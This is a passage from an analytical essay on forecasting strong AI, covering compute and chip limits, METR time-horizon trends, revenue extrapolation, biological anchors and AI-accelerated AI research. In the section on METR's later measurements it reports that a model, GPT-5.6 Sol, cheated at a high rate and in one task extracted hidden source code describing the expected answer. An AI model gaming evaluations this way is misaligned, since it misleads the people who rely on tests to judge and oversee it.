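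Growth could slow well before costs reach the trillions. So far, OpenAI has grown faster than the chip industry by taking a larger share of the industry's output. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year through 2025, while the world's stock of AI computing power grew threefold. OpenAI and Anthropic together had about 15 to 20% of the world's working supply at the end of 2025. If their share started at 20% and they kept growing a third faster than the world's total, they would have about 80% of it within five years. After that, they could grow only as fast as the industry does.

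Chip production will be hard to speed up. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes all the leading AI chips, and 80,000 Hours says they already take up about half of its most advanced capacity. Once they use all of it, output can grow only as fast as TSMC builds factories, and those factories need lithography machines from a single Dutch company, ASML. Even at full capacity, ASML might support growth of only 20% a year in chip production from 2029. With chips becoming 30% more efficient each year, total computing power would grow by a factor of 1.2 × 1.3, or about 1.5, each year.

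The slower rate in the GPT-8 example comes from that. It assumes a severe shortage, and growth could well be faster. The rate also covers the whole world's computing power, so the largest training run could grow faster for a while if companies devoted more of their chips to one model.

Electricity may be a limit too. 80,000 Hours estimates that, at current sales rates, AI chips will use at least 4% of American electricity by 2028. Another tenfold increase by 2030 would raise that to at least 40%, and builders would have to finish many power stations in two years.

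Training runs can't keep getting longer either. Longer runs have provided about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, but Epoch AI expects leading companies to reach a practical limit of about nine months around 2027. A company planning a longer run would usually do better to wait and start on newer chips.

Funding is already tight. Epoch AI expects the industry's spending on AI chips and data centres to approach a yearly rate of $1 trillion in 2026, almost 1% of world output. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported in June that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. Once the leading AI companies had used up the slack in world supply, total spending would have to more than double every year for their computing power to keep growing 4 times a year.

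In 2024, before most of this spending, Epoch AI estimated that the chips available by 2030 would allow a training run of between 1 × 10²⁹ and 5 × 10³⁰ FLOP. Under the 100-fold rule, the lower figure is just short of GPT-6 and the higher one is between GPT-6 and GPT-7. GPT-8 would need 400 times the higher figure.

AI companies could overcome some of these limits if they earned enough. Electricity is a small part of the cost of running a model, so they could afford to pay two or three times the normal price. TSMC has invested only about $150 billion over the last five years, and it could build much faster if its customers had trillions in revenue. 80,000 Hours estimates that the leading AI companies' revenue is now about $100 billion a year and has more than tripled every year since 2022. Four more years of that growth would bring it to roughly $10 trillion a year. But an AI that earned that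 much would probably be close to strong AI already, so relying on that revenue to overcome the limits more or less assumes what we are trying to forecast.

### Why the years before 2032 matter so much

Most sources expect the slowdown to begin at about the same time. *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that rapid growth in computing power, algorithms and data is technically feasible until around 2030, and reports disagreement about what happens afterwards. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) uses OpenAI's spending forecasts, which imply that the company's computing power will grow at about its past rate until 2028 and more slowly after that. The forum post *Slowdown After 2028* argues that repeating this decade's growth in pretraining compute would take until about 2050, unless AI becomes a transformative commercial success by about 2029.

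Progress in algorithms would probably slow as well, because researchers need computing power to test their ideas. It also depends on the number of researchers. OpenAI grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 in March 2025, and no company can multiply its staff by ten every four years for long. 80,000 Hours estimates that if growth in computing power and the research workforce both slowed dramatically, progress that used to take two years could take five to seven.

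In a simple model, slower growth in effective compute lowers the chance that strong AI arrives in any given year. Suppose a forecaster has no idea how much effective compute strong AI needs, and gives each further factor of ten a 10% chance of being enough. If effective compute grows 12 times a year, it gains about 1.1 factors of ten annually, so strong AI has roughly an 11% chance of arriving in any one year. If growth then falls to 1.5 times a year for training compute and 1.7 times for algorithms, effective compute grows 2.6 times a year, or 0.4 factors of ten, and the yearly chance drops to about 4%.

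A forecaster who reasons like this will put a lot of probability on the next few years and much less on each year after that. 80,000 Hours calls the period from 2028 to 2032 the "moment of truth" for this reason. It very roughly gives a 40% chance to transformative AI within the next few years, 30% to a slower path that gets there before 2036, and 30% to everything else, but says these numbers can move by 25 percentage points depending on the day.

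The model assumes that enough effective compute will produce strong AI. If strong AI instead depends on an idea that nobody has had yet, the yearly chance of it arriving should fall less sharply after 2030, because researchers' computing power will still grow each year and somebody could have the idea in 2040 as easily as in 2029.

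## What date do measured trends in AI ability give?

Forecasters who rely on computing power have to guess how much of it strong AI needs. They can partly avoid that guess by measuring how fast models' abilities are improving and extending the trend. The best-known measurements come from METR, the non-profit behind the software test whose results LEAP's experts tried to predict. If METR's recent trend continues, in 2028 models will complete software tasks that take a person a month, and in 2029 they will complete tasks that take a year. Such models could still fall well short of strong AI.

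### How METR measures ability

A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, where length is the time a human expert would need. It describes the difficulty of tasks the model can handle, though people often mistake it for how long the model can work alone. Models usually finish tasks several times faster than people do, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

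METR uses self-contained tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and results that software can score. It pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to do the tasks as quickly as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, it counts as a two-hour task.

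Each model then attempts every task six times, working as an agent with tools, and reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating. Models nearly always succeed at the shortest tasks and usually fail at the longest. METR fits an S-shaped curve to the results, which we can write as:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's 50% horizon, and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the formula gives a 50% chance of success. The 80% horizon is the shorter task length at which it gives 80%.

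METR first estimated GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes for 50% success and 25 minutes for 80% (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*, a page of forum posts). Those two figures give a k of about 0.8. On the same curve, GPT-5 would succeed 99% of the time only at tasks of about half a minute. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more very short tasks, so the half-minute figure only roughly indicates how much the required reliability matters.

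The results are also much more uneven than the curve suggests. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded on every attempt at about a third, failed every attempt at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### How fast the time horizon is growing

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) found that the 50% horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026 METR expanded its collection from 170 tasks to 228 and recalculated the trend. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) gives a doubling time of 196 days for the whole period, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. 80,000 Hours rounds the doubling time to seven months before 2024 and four months since.

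These are METR's estimates for some of the leading models, with 95% confidence intervals:

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 hours |
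| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

GPT-5's horizon is more than an hour longer here than in METR's first measurement, mostly because the tasks changed.

The last figure is from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, predicted in January that the best horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of 2026. By early March she thought her prediction was much too low. She also warned against taking the 12-hour figure literally, because the test had very few tasks left that the best models couldn't do.

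Part of the acceleration may come from the measuring scale. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results for 26 models and found that tasks of 2 minutes and tasks of 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The leading models passed through the easier range between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is when growth appeared to speed up. But the faster rate seems real, because the horizon then rose from 1 hour to 5.3 hours in the nine months to Claude Opus 4.5, doubling in less than four months, on a part of the scale where Fithian found no similar effect.

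By spring 2026, METR's test could no longer fully measure the models' abilities. When METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on 8 May, it warned that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. The model's 80% horizon, just over three hours, was still within range. Todd dates the three-hour mark to April.

METR could not give a firm figure for some later models. In June it tested Anthropic's Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and concluded that these were not enough to set an upper limit on the model's ability (METR, 2026). GPT-5.6 Sol's score depended heavily on how METR counted cheating. The model's rate of detected cheating was at least as high as that of any other public model METR had tested in its standard setup (METR, 2026). In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

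In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements, with much longer tasks and some open-ended ones added. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling every 3.6 months. The week-long horizon is presumably measured at METR's usual 50% success rate. If Astra's 80% horizon is shorter by the same proportion as GPT-5's was, it is about seven hours, which fits a doubling roughly every four months since April.

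### Extending the trend

A month of full-time work is about 167 hours, or 56 times the three-hour mark. Since 2^5.8 ≈ 56, the 80% horizon has to double 5.8 times to reach a month. At four months per doubling, it gets there 23 months after April 2026, in March 2028. Reaching a year of work, about 2,000 hours, takes 9.4 doublings from three hours.

| Starting point | Doubling time | Month-long tasks | Year-long tasks |
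|---|---|---|---|
| 3 hours at 80% success, April 2026 | 4 months | March 2028 | May 2029 |
| 3 hours at 80% success, April 2026 | 7 months | August 2029 | September 2031 |
| 3 hours at 80% success, September 2026 | 4 months | August 2028 | October 2029 |
| 3 hours at 80% success, September 2026 | 7 months | Early 2030 | Early 2032 |
| 40 hours at 50% success, September 2026 | 3.6 months | April 2027 | May 2028 |

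Some accounts put the three-hour mark in September 2026, and the middle rows show what that would mean. METR's May update supports the April date.

Errors in the measured horizons affect the forecast date less than errors in the doubling time. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, found that a systematic error in the human times could shift every horizon by a factor of 2.3. That is 1.2 doublings, or about five months if the horizon doubles every four months. Using a seven-month doubling time instead of a four-month one moves the date for year-long tasks by more than two years. ErnestScribbler found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, though it could still be wrong if METR had hired stronger people for the harder tasks.

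Companies might have distorted the trend by training models on tasks similar to METR's. *How to game the METR plot* points out that METR published the topic of every task, and that only 14 tasks fell in the range of one to four hours, where the leading models' time horizons were for most of 2025. A company that trained its models on those topics, even by accident, could have raised its score considerably. This is a fair criticism of the 2025 figures, but it is harder to explain the whole rise since then this way, because the horizon has moved well beyond the range of those 14 tasks.

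The faster doubling has lasted more than two years, so it is the better guide to 2027. It is less reliable for 2029, because growth in computing power will probably be slowing by then.

### Would a model that completes year-long tasks be strong AI?

METR says that even an eight-hour horizon would not let AI automate every job. METR's test tasks are cleaner than most real work, which often involves other people and goals that software can't score. METR found that models did worse on messier tasks, and that they did substantially worse when people judged their work as a whole than when automatic tests scored it.

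METR tested this more directly in its November update. It asked models to design new tests of AI, which its employees routinely do, and the employees found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Both tasks depend on judgement, which is hard to train by reinforcement learning because no program can check the result. METR had noticed similar weaknesses in Mythos 5, which sometimes misread subtle instructions and chose poor measures of success for an open-ended research task. METR thought the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks.

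Another difference is that METR's human experts come to each task knowing nothing about the project, so a two-hour task is one that would take a new employee or a freelancer two hours. Someone who already knew the project might need only half an hour, and every horizon measured against such people would then be a quarter as long.

However, if horizons on real work are shorter by a fixed factor, that only delays the date. If they are a quarter as long but double just as often, models reach any given length two doublings later, which is eight months at the current rate. Even if they are a hundredth as long, the delay is only a little over two years. The conclusion changes much more if ability at messy work grows more slowly, or if some part of it hardly grows at all.

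Weak evidence suggests that AI ability is growing at similar rates outside software. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) looked at other kinds of task, including self-driving and operating a computer, and found similar exponential trends but very different horizons. METR expects the horizons for all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude. The evidence is weak because most of the tests outside software have clear right answers and some of the data are less reliable than METR's own.

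Figures from inside AI companies suggest that AI may be improving more slowly at real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared extrapolations of METR's trend with data that OpenAI and Google had published about how their own staff use AI. The extrapolation gave an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models on 1 September, which was 133 times OpenAI's figure (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations implied.

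The gap is probably less than 133-fold. The 26.7-hour figure is a reconstruction from Epoch AI's capabilities index, and using the seven hours estimated above for Astra instead would make the gap about 36-fold. Some critics also objected that the companies' data include impossible tasks. If more than a fifth of the tasks were impossible, no model could reach 80% success at any length. But that would not explain why the internal horizon grew slowly, unless the share of impossible tasks also rose. Four months is a short period for judging a growth rate, but this is the best evidence so far that METR's trend will give too early a date for strong AI.

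A model wouldn't need to finish every year-long project to match skilled people, because they fail at long projects too. An 80% success rate, which means that one such project in five fails, is therefore less of an obstacle than it looks. METR's task lengths come only from the human attempts that succeeded. When ErnestScribbler took the failed attempts into account, the models' horizons rose by 28 to 47%.

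No finite time horizon corresponds exactly to strong AI. Skilled people can, by definition, do the tasks that METR times them on, however long those are, while a horizon that grows exponentially is always finite. If strong AI arrives, the horizon must either start to grow faster than exponentially or become so long that the remaining difference from skilled people no longer matters. METR tried fitting a curve that rises to infinity at a definite date, but an exponential fitted the data up to March 2025 much better.

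Checking whether a model has reached a year-long horizon will be very hard. The January 2026 version of the test had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of them. Paying one person $100 an hour to attempt a year-long task would cost $200,000, and by the time they finished, the leading models' horizon would have doubled three times. Companies will probably learn that models can do such projects by giving them real ones, as happened with unsolved problems in mathematics.

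The extrapolation is still useful despite these problems. Sarma and colleagues suggest that once AI can complete software projects of several weeks on its own, governments should reconsider any plan that assumes strong AI is far away. On METR's trend, AI could reach that point in 2027. For strong AI in general, 2028 or 2029 looks too early as a central estimate, because AI's ability at messy work would have to catch up with its ability at clean work very quickly. 80,000 Hours extrapolates to a "digital worker", able to do most jobs that a person can do on a computer, by the early 2030s. That seems more reasonable if AI improves at messy work about as fast as at clean work, because it allows a few years for the gap between them.

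### Extending revenue instead

Revenue avoids the problem of clean tasks, since customers pay for AI that helps with their actual work. Todd reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had combined revenue of $100 billion a year by July 2026, and that Anthropic alone was at about $65 billion a year in September. If the leading companies' revenue keeps more than tripling each year, it will reach about $10 trillion around 2030.

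$10 trillion would be about 9% of today's world output. Workers receive roughly half of that output, so it would be nearly a fifth of what people earn from work. Customers would be unlikely to spend that much on a tool that only drafted emails and fixed code, so AI would probably be doing a large share of all intellectual work.

The date depends heavily on the growth rate, and companies rarely keep tripling their revenue once they are large. If revenue doubles each year, it reaches $10 trillion in early 2033, and if it grows 50% a year, it gets there in about 2038. Todd thinks revenue may be the one thing he has been too optimistic about, as his median forecast for the end of 2026 was $225 billion.

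Revenue is also an unreliable guide to ability, even if the growth continues. Competition could make AI so cheap that developers earned far less than $10 trillion from strong AI. A weaker model could earn a great deal if every office worker needed a subscription, although $1,000 a year from each of a billion people would be only $1 trillion. The extrapolation is useful mainly as a check on the time horizon. If models could do month-long tasks in 2028 but revenue had hardly grown, that would suggest the tasks had little to do with the work customers wanted done.

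### Comparing computers with the brain

Before anyone had measured time horizons, the most influential forecast of when strong AI would arrive was "biological anchors", which Ajeya Cotra published in 2020 while working at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. It used the human brain to estimate how much computing power strong AI would need. Cotra was forecasting transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

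Her starting point was an estimate that the brain performs the equivalent of about 10¹⁵ operations a second. A person who has lived for 30 years has been learning for about a billion seconds, so one possible anchor for training compute is:

10¹⁵ operations a second × 10⁹ seconds = 10²⁴ operations

GPT-4 used about 20 times as much, so this anchor on its own would have put transformative AI in the past. Cotra gave it little weight because machines seem to learn much less efficiently than people. Her highest anchor was the computation performed by the nervous systems of all our ancestors over the course of evolution, which she estimated at about 10⁴¹ operations. She gave most weight to anchors in between, for which she assumed a neural network about as powerful as the brain and used results from machine learning to estimate how much training it would need.

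She then projected when a company could afford each amount. She expected chips to become cheaper, companies to spend more, and better algorithms to reduce the number of operations required. The weighted anchors together gave a median date of about 2050. In 2022 Cotra moved the median to about 2040, and said the change came mostly from further thought and conversations with other people, and much less from events.

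Cotra's least accurate input turned out to be the rate of progress in algorithms. Cotra assumed that better algorithms would halve the computing power required every two to three years. At that rate, a thousandfold reduction, which is ten halvings, takes 20 to 30 years. 80,000 Hours estimates that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, which would shorten this to just over six years.

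Cotra had only one real study to draw on. It found that the computing power required for image recognition had halved about every 16 months, and she assumed somewhat slower progress for transformative AI. Even the study's rate would have been too slow, since ten halvings would have taken 13 years. Her other main inputs have proved much more accurate.

Cotra's 2022 revision changed about five parts of the argument, and none of the changes was simply a higher rate of progress in algorithms, so the error can't all be blamed on one number. A reasonable person could therefore have used the same method in 2020 and reached a considerably earlier date. Some readers suspect that she chose inputs that gave a respectable-sounding answer, perhaps without realising it, though this seems hard to test. Forecasts based on computing power have since moved earlier, and Sarma and colleagues report that the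 central estimates of these forecasts now fall in the 2030s.

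## Could AI that does AI research bring the date forward?

The extrapolations above assume that AI will keep improving at a steady rate. If AI takes over much of the work of improving AI, progress could speed up, and the dates they give would be too late. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project concluded that this had probably begun, and forecast that AI research would be fully automated in 2027. It gave most weight to an outside assessment of one company, Anthropic, which redacted most of the key evidence.

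### How the feedback would work

AI companies improve their algorithms largely by experiment. Researchers think of a change to the way a model learns, write the code to test it, train a small model with the change and compare it with one trained the old way. AI could speed this up in four steps:

1. AI writes the code faster than people do, so experiments are ready sooner.
2. The company runs more experiments and finds more ways to improve its algorithms.
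3. Better algorithms produce a more capable model from the same computing power.
4. The new model codes faster still, and takes over other parts of the job, such as choosing which experiments to run.

This doesn't guarantee acceleration, because researchers find the easiest improvements first and later ones take more work. Progress speeds up only if each gain in research output outweighs the growing difficulty of the next gain. Suppose that each step in AI ability doubles the research a company does in a month, and that each step needs d times as much research as the one before. Then:

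time for the next step = time for the last step × d/2

If d is 1.5 and the first step takes 12 months, the next three take about 9, 7 and 5 months. However many steps followed, they would all finish within four years of the start, though in practice a shortage of something else would prevent this. If d is 3, the steps take 12, 18 and 27 months, and progress slows even though AI does more research at each step.

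Companies can also keep up the pace by adding people and chips. Cotra (2026) says in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that they offset the growing difficulty of research this way before AI helped much.

### What the companies measure

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimates that when the company's agents were given research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, they completed 46% without help in October, up from 23% in March. The October figure was 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing the code that serves models to users, so researchers still have to step in often.

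These results are well below what METR's tests suggest. GPT-6 Astra's 50% time horizon on those tests is about a working week, at least ten times the length of the tasks that OpenAI's agents complete in a little under half of attempts. The improvement since March is also hard to interpret. Researchers may be giving the agents harder tasks as they improve, which would hide some of the progress, or researchers may have learnt which tasks the agents do well.

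In September OpenAI said it had met its goal of building an "automated research intern", and it aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI published its account of how AI was speeding up its research at about the same time as Pachocki called for the industry to slow down.

Anthropic estimated in September that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised this work, and the estimate relies on ratings from Anthropic's own models. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because the figure counts lines of code regardless of quality.

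All these figures describe how much work AI does. The feedback argument also requires that the models improve faster as a result. From August to October, METR investigated whether this was happening at Anthropic by interviewing about 15 employees and studying internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment but received free use of Anthropic's models.

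METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3. The main published evidence is Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capabilities index, which has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the earlier period. Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gives 1.4.

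METR also guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration, and that it found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But outsiders can't check most of METR's reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

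### Why doubling the pace is so hard

Cotra argues that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have made researchers much more than twice as productive. At the rates given earlier for training compute and algorithms, effective compute grows 4 × 3 = 12-fold a year. Doubling that pace would mean growing 12 × 12 = 144-fold in one year. If training compute still grows only 4-fold, algorithms have to improve 36-fold, which is about 3.3 times their old pace on a logarithmic scale. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 times to allow for uncertainty about the size and cause of the acceleration.

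Researchers also need chips for their experiments. If labour and chips matter equally, and the supply of chips grows no faster than before, the speed at which algorithms improve is proportional to the square root of labour. Improving them 2 to 3 times as fast then takes 4 to 9 times as much labour. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra puts the required gain today at roughly tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about twelvefold. The match is encouraging, but Cotra's figure could easily be off by a factor of two, and the staff's figure is also a guess.

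### The AI Futures Project's model

The AI Futures Project uses a mathematical model of this feedback to forecast several milestones:

- **Automated coder:** the leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
- **Superhuman AI researcher:** the company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than employ a team of the world's best human researchers without AI.
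- **Top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI):** AI is at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

TED-AI is the closest of these to strong AI, but it is a higher standard. Strong AI only has to match skilled people, so it should arrive somewhat earlier.

The model's inputs include trends in computing power and staff numbers, the current speed-up from AI, and estimates of AI's research taste (its skill at choosing worthwhile experiments). From these it calculates how fast effective compute grows, how much more research AI can do as a result, and how much that speeds up further growth. It then gives a range of dates for each milestone.

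The forecasters also have to decide how capable an automated coder must be. In August they used three methods, based on time horizons, company revenue and how much AI speeds up coding. They preferred the last and published a simple version of it. Daniel Kokotajlo, who founded the project, estimated that AI made coding 2 times as fast, that the amount by which this multiple exceeded 1 was doubling every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to a 20-fold speed-up. His estimates imply an automated coder in May 2028, because growing that amount from 1 to 19 takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months.

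The full model gives an earlier date because faster coding also speeds up the growth in AI ability. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's August update quoted the full model's output for Kokotajlo. The median date for the automated coder was October 2027, with a 10% chance by November 2026 and a 90% chance by May 2031.

### How the forecasters' dates have moved

The AI Futures Project became famous through *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a detailed scenario in which AI goes from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027. The writers considered 2027 the most likely single year for AGI, but their median dates were later. *Introducing AI 2027*, a post on Astral Codex Ten by one of the co-authors, suggested reading the scenario as an 80th-percentile fast case. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, the project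 later corrected newspapers that had reported the writers as confident about 2027.

The table follows Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, another of the writers. The milestones changed along the way, so the rows aren't strictly comparable.

| Forecast made | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Rapid self-improvement in 2028 | Superhuman coder in 2030 |
| January 2026 | Automated coder in late 2029 | Automated coder in early 2032 |
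| April 2026 | Automated coder in mid-2028 | Automated coder in mid-2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher in 2027 | Superhuman AI researcher in 2027 |

The January dates come from a new model. According to AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), the new model put full coding automation three to five years later than the old one did, largely because the forecasters now expected AI to speed up research less before then.

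By April they had moved most of the way back. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) attributes this partly to faster growth in METR's time horizons. Claude Opus 4.6 had also impressed Kokotajlo so much that he lowered his estimate of the 80% time horizon an automated coder would need, from three years to one. If the horizon doubles every four months, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months.

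In August Kokotajlo's median for TED-AI was November 2028, according to the same reader's comment, and he gave it a 23% chance of arriving before 2028. Five days after METR published its assessment of Anthropic, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) responded with *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. All the forecasters now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, and they give TED-AI a 35 to 65% chance of arriving before 2028, assuming nobody substantially slows development on purpose.

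They calculated that AI was making overall progress about 1.7 times as fast, which is roughly what we get by attributing 80% of a doubling to AI (2^0.8 ≈ 1.7). Even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance of so large a speed-up by November. They then estimated the date of a superhuman AI researcher in several ways:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
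|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up that Anthropic's staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing effect of each point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only the model's runs that match a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

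The last date moves later if the runs must also match a speed-up of only 1.2 times in May.

Most of these methods use data from Anthropic, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if their data were independent. If Anthropic's recent progress was unusual, or METR misjudged its cause, several of the dates would be too early for the same reason. The forecasters also published quickly and warned that their modelling might contain errors. I would therefore give their August dates some weight too, particularly since the analysis of Anthropic's benchmark scores allows for a speed-up as small as 1.1 times. We will soon be able to check a forecast with a median of February 2027.

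### Are there enough chips for the experiments?

METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation for Anthropic's acceleration, but Anthropic may have given its researchers many more chips for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that companies have a strong reason to do this when their researchers become more productive. Allowing for the extra chips reduces AI's share of the acceleration from 80% to less than half.

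Tadepalli uses a formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45

Doubling both labour and compute doubles progress, while doubling labour alone increases it by only 46%. If Anthropic did increase both, it will need more chips to repeat the gain. It could divert some from serving customers, but it would lose revenue, and the world's supply of chips will probably grow more slowly after 2028.

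A shortage of chips would weaken the feedback but might not stop it. In Greenblatt's formula, ten times the labour with the same chips still gives 3.5 times the progress. AI could also design smaller experiments, or cancel bad ones early. But the formula may fail at such extremes, because a researcher with ten times as many ideas who can't test them may learn very little. I think the chip shortage is the most serious objection, because companies can copy an AI researcher much more easily than they can build a chip factory.

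### Does the slowest task set the pace?

Suppose a researcher spends 20 hours of a 40-hour week on coding and 20 on everything else, such as interpreting results and deciding what to try next. If AI makes coding ten times as fast, the same work takes 2 + 20 = 22 hours, so the researcher is only 1.8 times as productive. Even if coding took no time, the work would still take 20 hours, so productivity would only double.

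AI can speed up the other half of the job too. If it also halves the remaining 20 hours, the work takes 12 hours and productivity is 3.3 times as high. Something like this may already be happening at Anthropic, where engineers merge eight times as much code as they used to. METR's Thomas Kwa considers the case in which non-coding work is a strict bottleneck. If that work took up half the week, faster coding could at most double the code an engineer produced. Some of the code merged at Anthropic is probably less valuable, but an eightfold increase is hard to reconcile with a strict bottleneck.

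METR's main measurement also includes the effect of every bottleneck so far, because it tracks how fast the finished models improve. The objection matters more for future progress. Brendan Halstead, another of the forecasters, thinks that AI's judgement and willingness to do what people want could become the bottleneck if they improve more slowly than its technical skill. Some evidence suggests that its judgement is improving too. In preliminary results cited by the AI Futures Project, Claude Opus 5 matched human experts in research taste, though only on tasks whose answers testers could verify.

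### Can we believe the reported speed-ups?

Anthropic's staff said in April that AI made them about 4 times as productive at coding. A METR study had measured a speed-up of only 1.04 to 1.2 times, although METR thought this was too low because developers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part.

In Kokotajlo's simple calculation, when the automated coder arrives depends heavily on which of these figures it starts from. Starting from 2 gives May 2028, 4 gives September 2027, and 1.04 gives spring 2030.

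Staff reports of their own productivity rose from 1.25 times to 4 times in seven months, and that rise is harder to dismiss than the level of the reports. The earlier figure was a median from people chosen for their heavy use of Anthropic's coding tool, while the later one was a geometric mean. Heavy users probably report larger gains, so choosing them for the earlier survey probably made the rise look smaller than it was. But staff may also have become more enthusiastic, which could have inflated the later reports. Scores on the capabilities index are better evidence than either survey because they don't depend on how productive anyone feels.

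### What if the missing ingredient is data?

An AI that does AI research can generate data about that research by running experiments, with results in hours or days. In a podcast interview that Rodriguez and Cox (2026) summarise, Kokotajlo used this point to answer the objection that current models need far more data than people do. Lifland is more cautious. The project's model assumes that data improves in proportion to algorithms, and he thinks that treating data separately would make the dates somewhat later if companies can't rely on AI-generated data.

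Kokotajlo's answer is convincing for AI research, but less so for the rest of intellectual work. People have to wait to find out whether a hospital reorganisation was wise or a new product will sell, and much of what experienced people know about such decisions was never written down. Automated AI research could therefore arrive years before strong AI.

A superhuman AI researcher might shorten that gap by finding algorithms that learn from less data. People can become competent managers or doctors without reading millions of books, so such algorithms are presumably possible. The AI Futures Project's forecasters must expect something like this to happen quickly, since they give TED-AI up to a 65% chance of arriving before 2028.

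### How much earlier could strong AI arrive?

Strong AI could arrive considerably earlier even if the speed-up never grows. Suppose that at the old pace it would arrive in five years, in December 2031. If progress stays 1.7 times as fast, it would arrive in just under three years, by about November 2029. With a speed-up of 1.2 times, it would arrive in early 2031. We shouldn't apply the full correction to every forecast in the previous section, because trends measured during 2026 already include some of the acceleration.

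If the acceleration compounds, strong AI would arrive much earlier. Cotra calculates that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. That would require research output to keep growing faster than the difficulty of the next improvement, with few additional chips. One year of faster progress at one company is too little evidence to assume this will happen.

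## Why do some researchers expect it to take decades?

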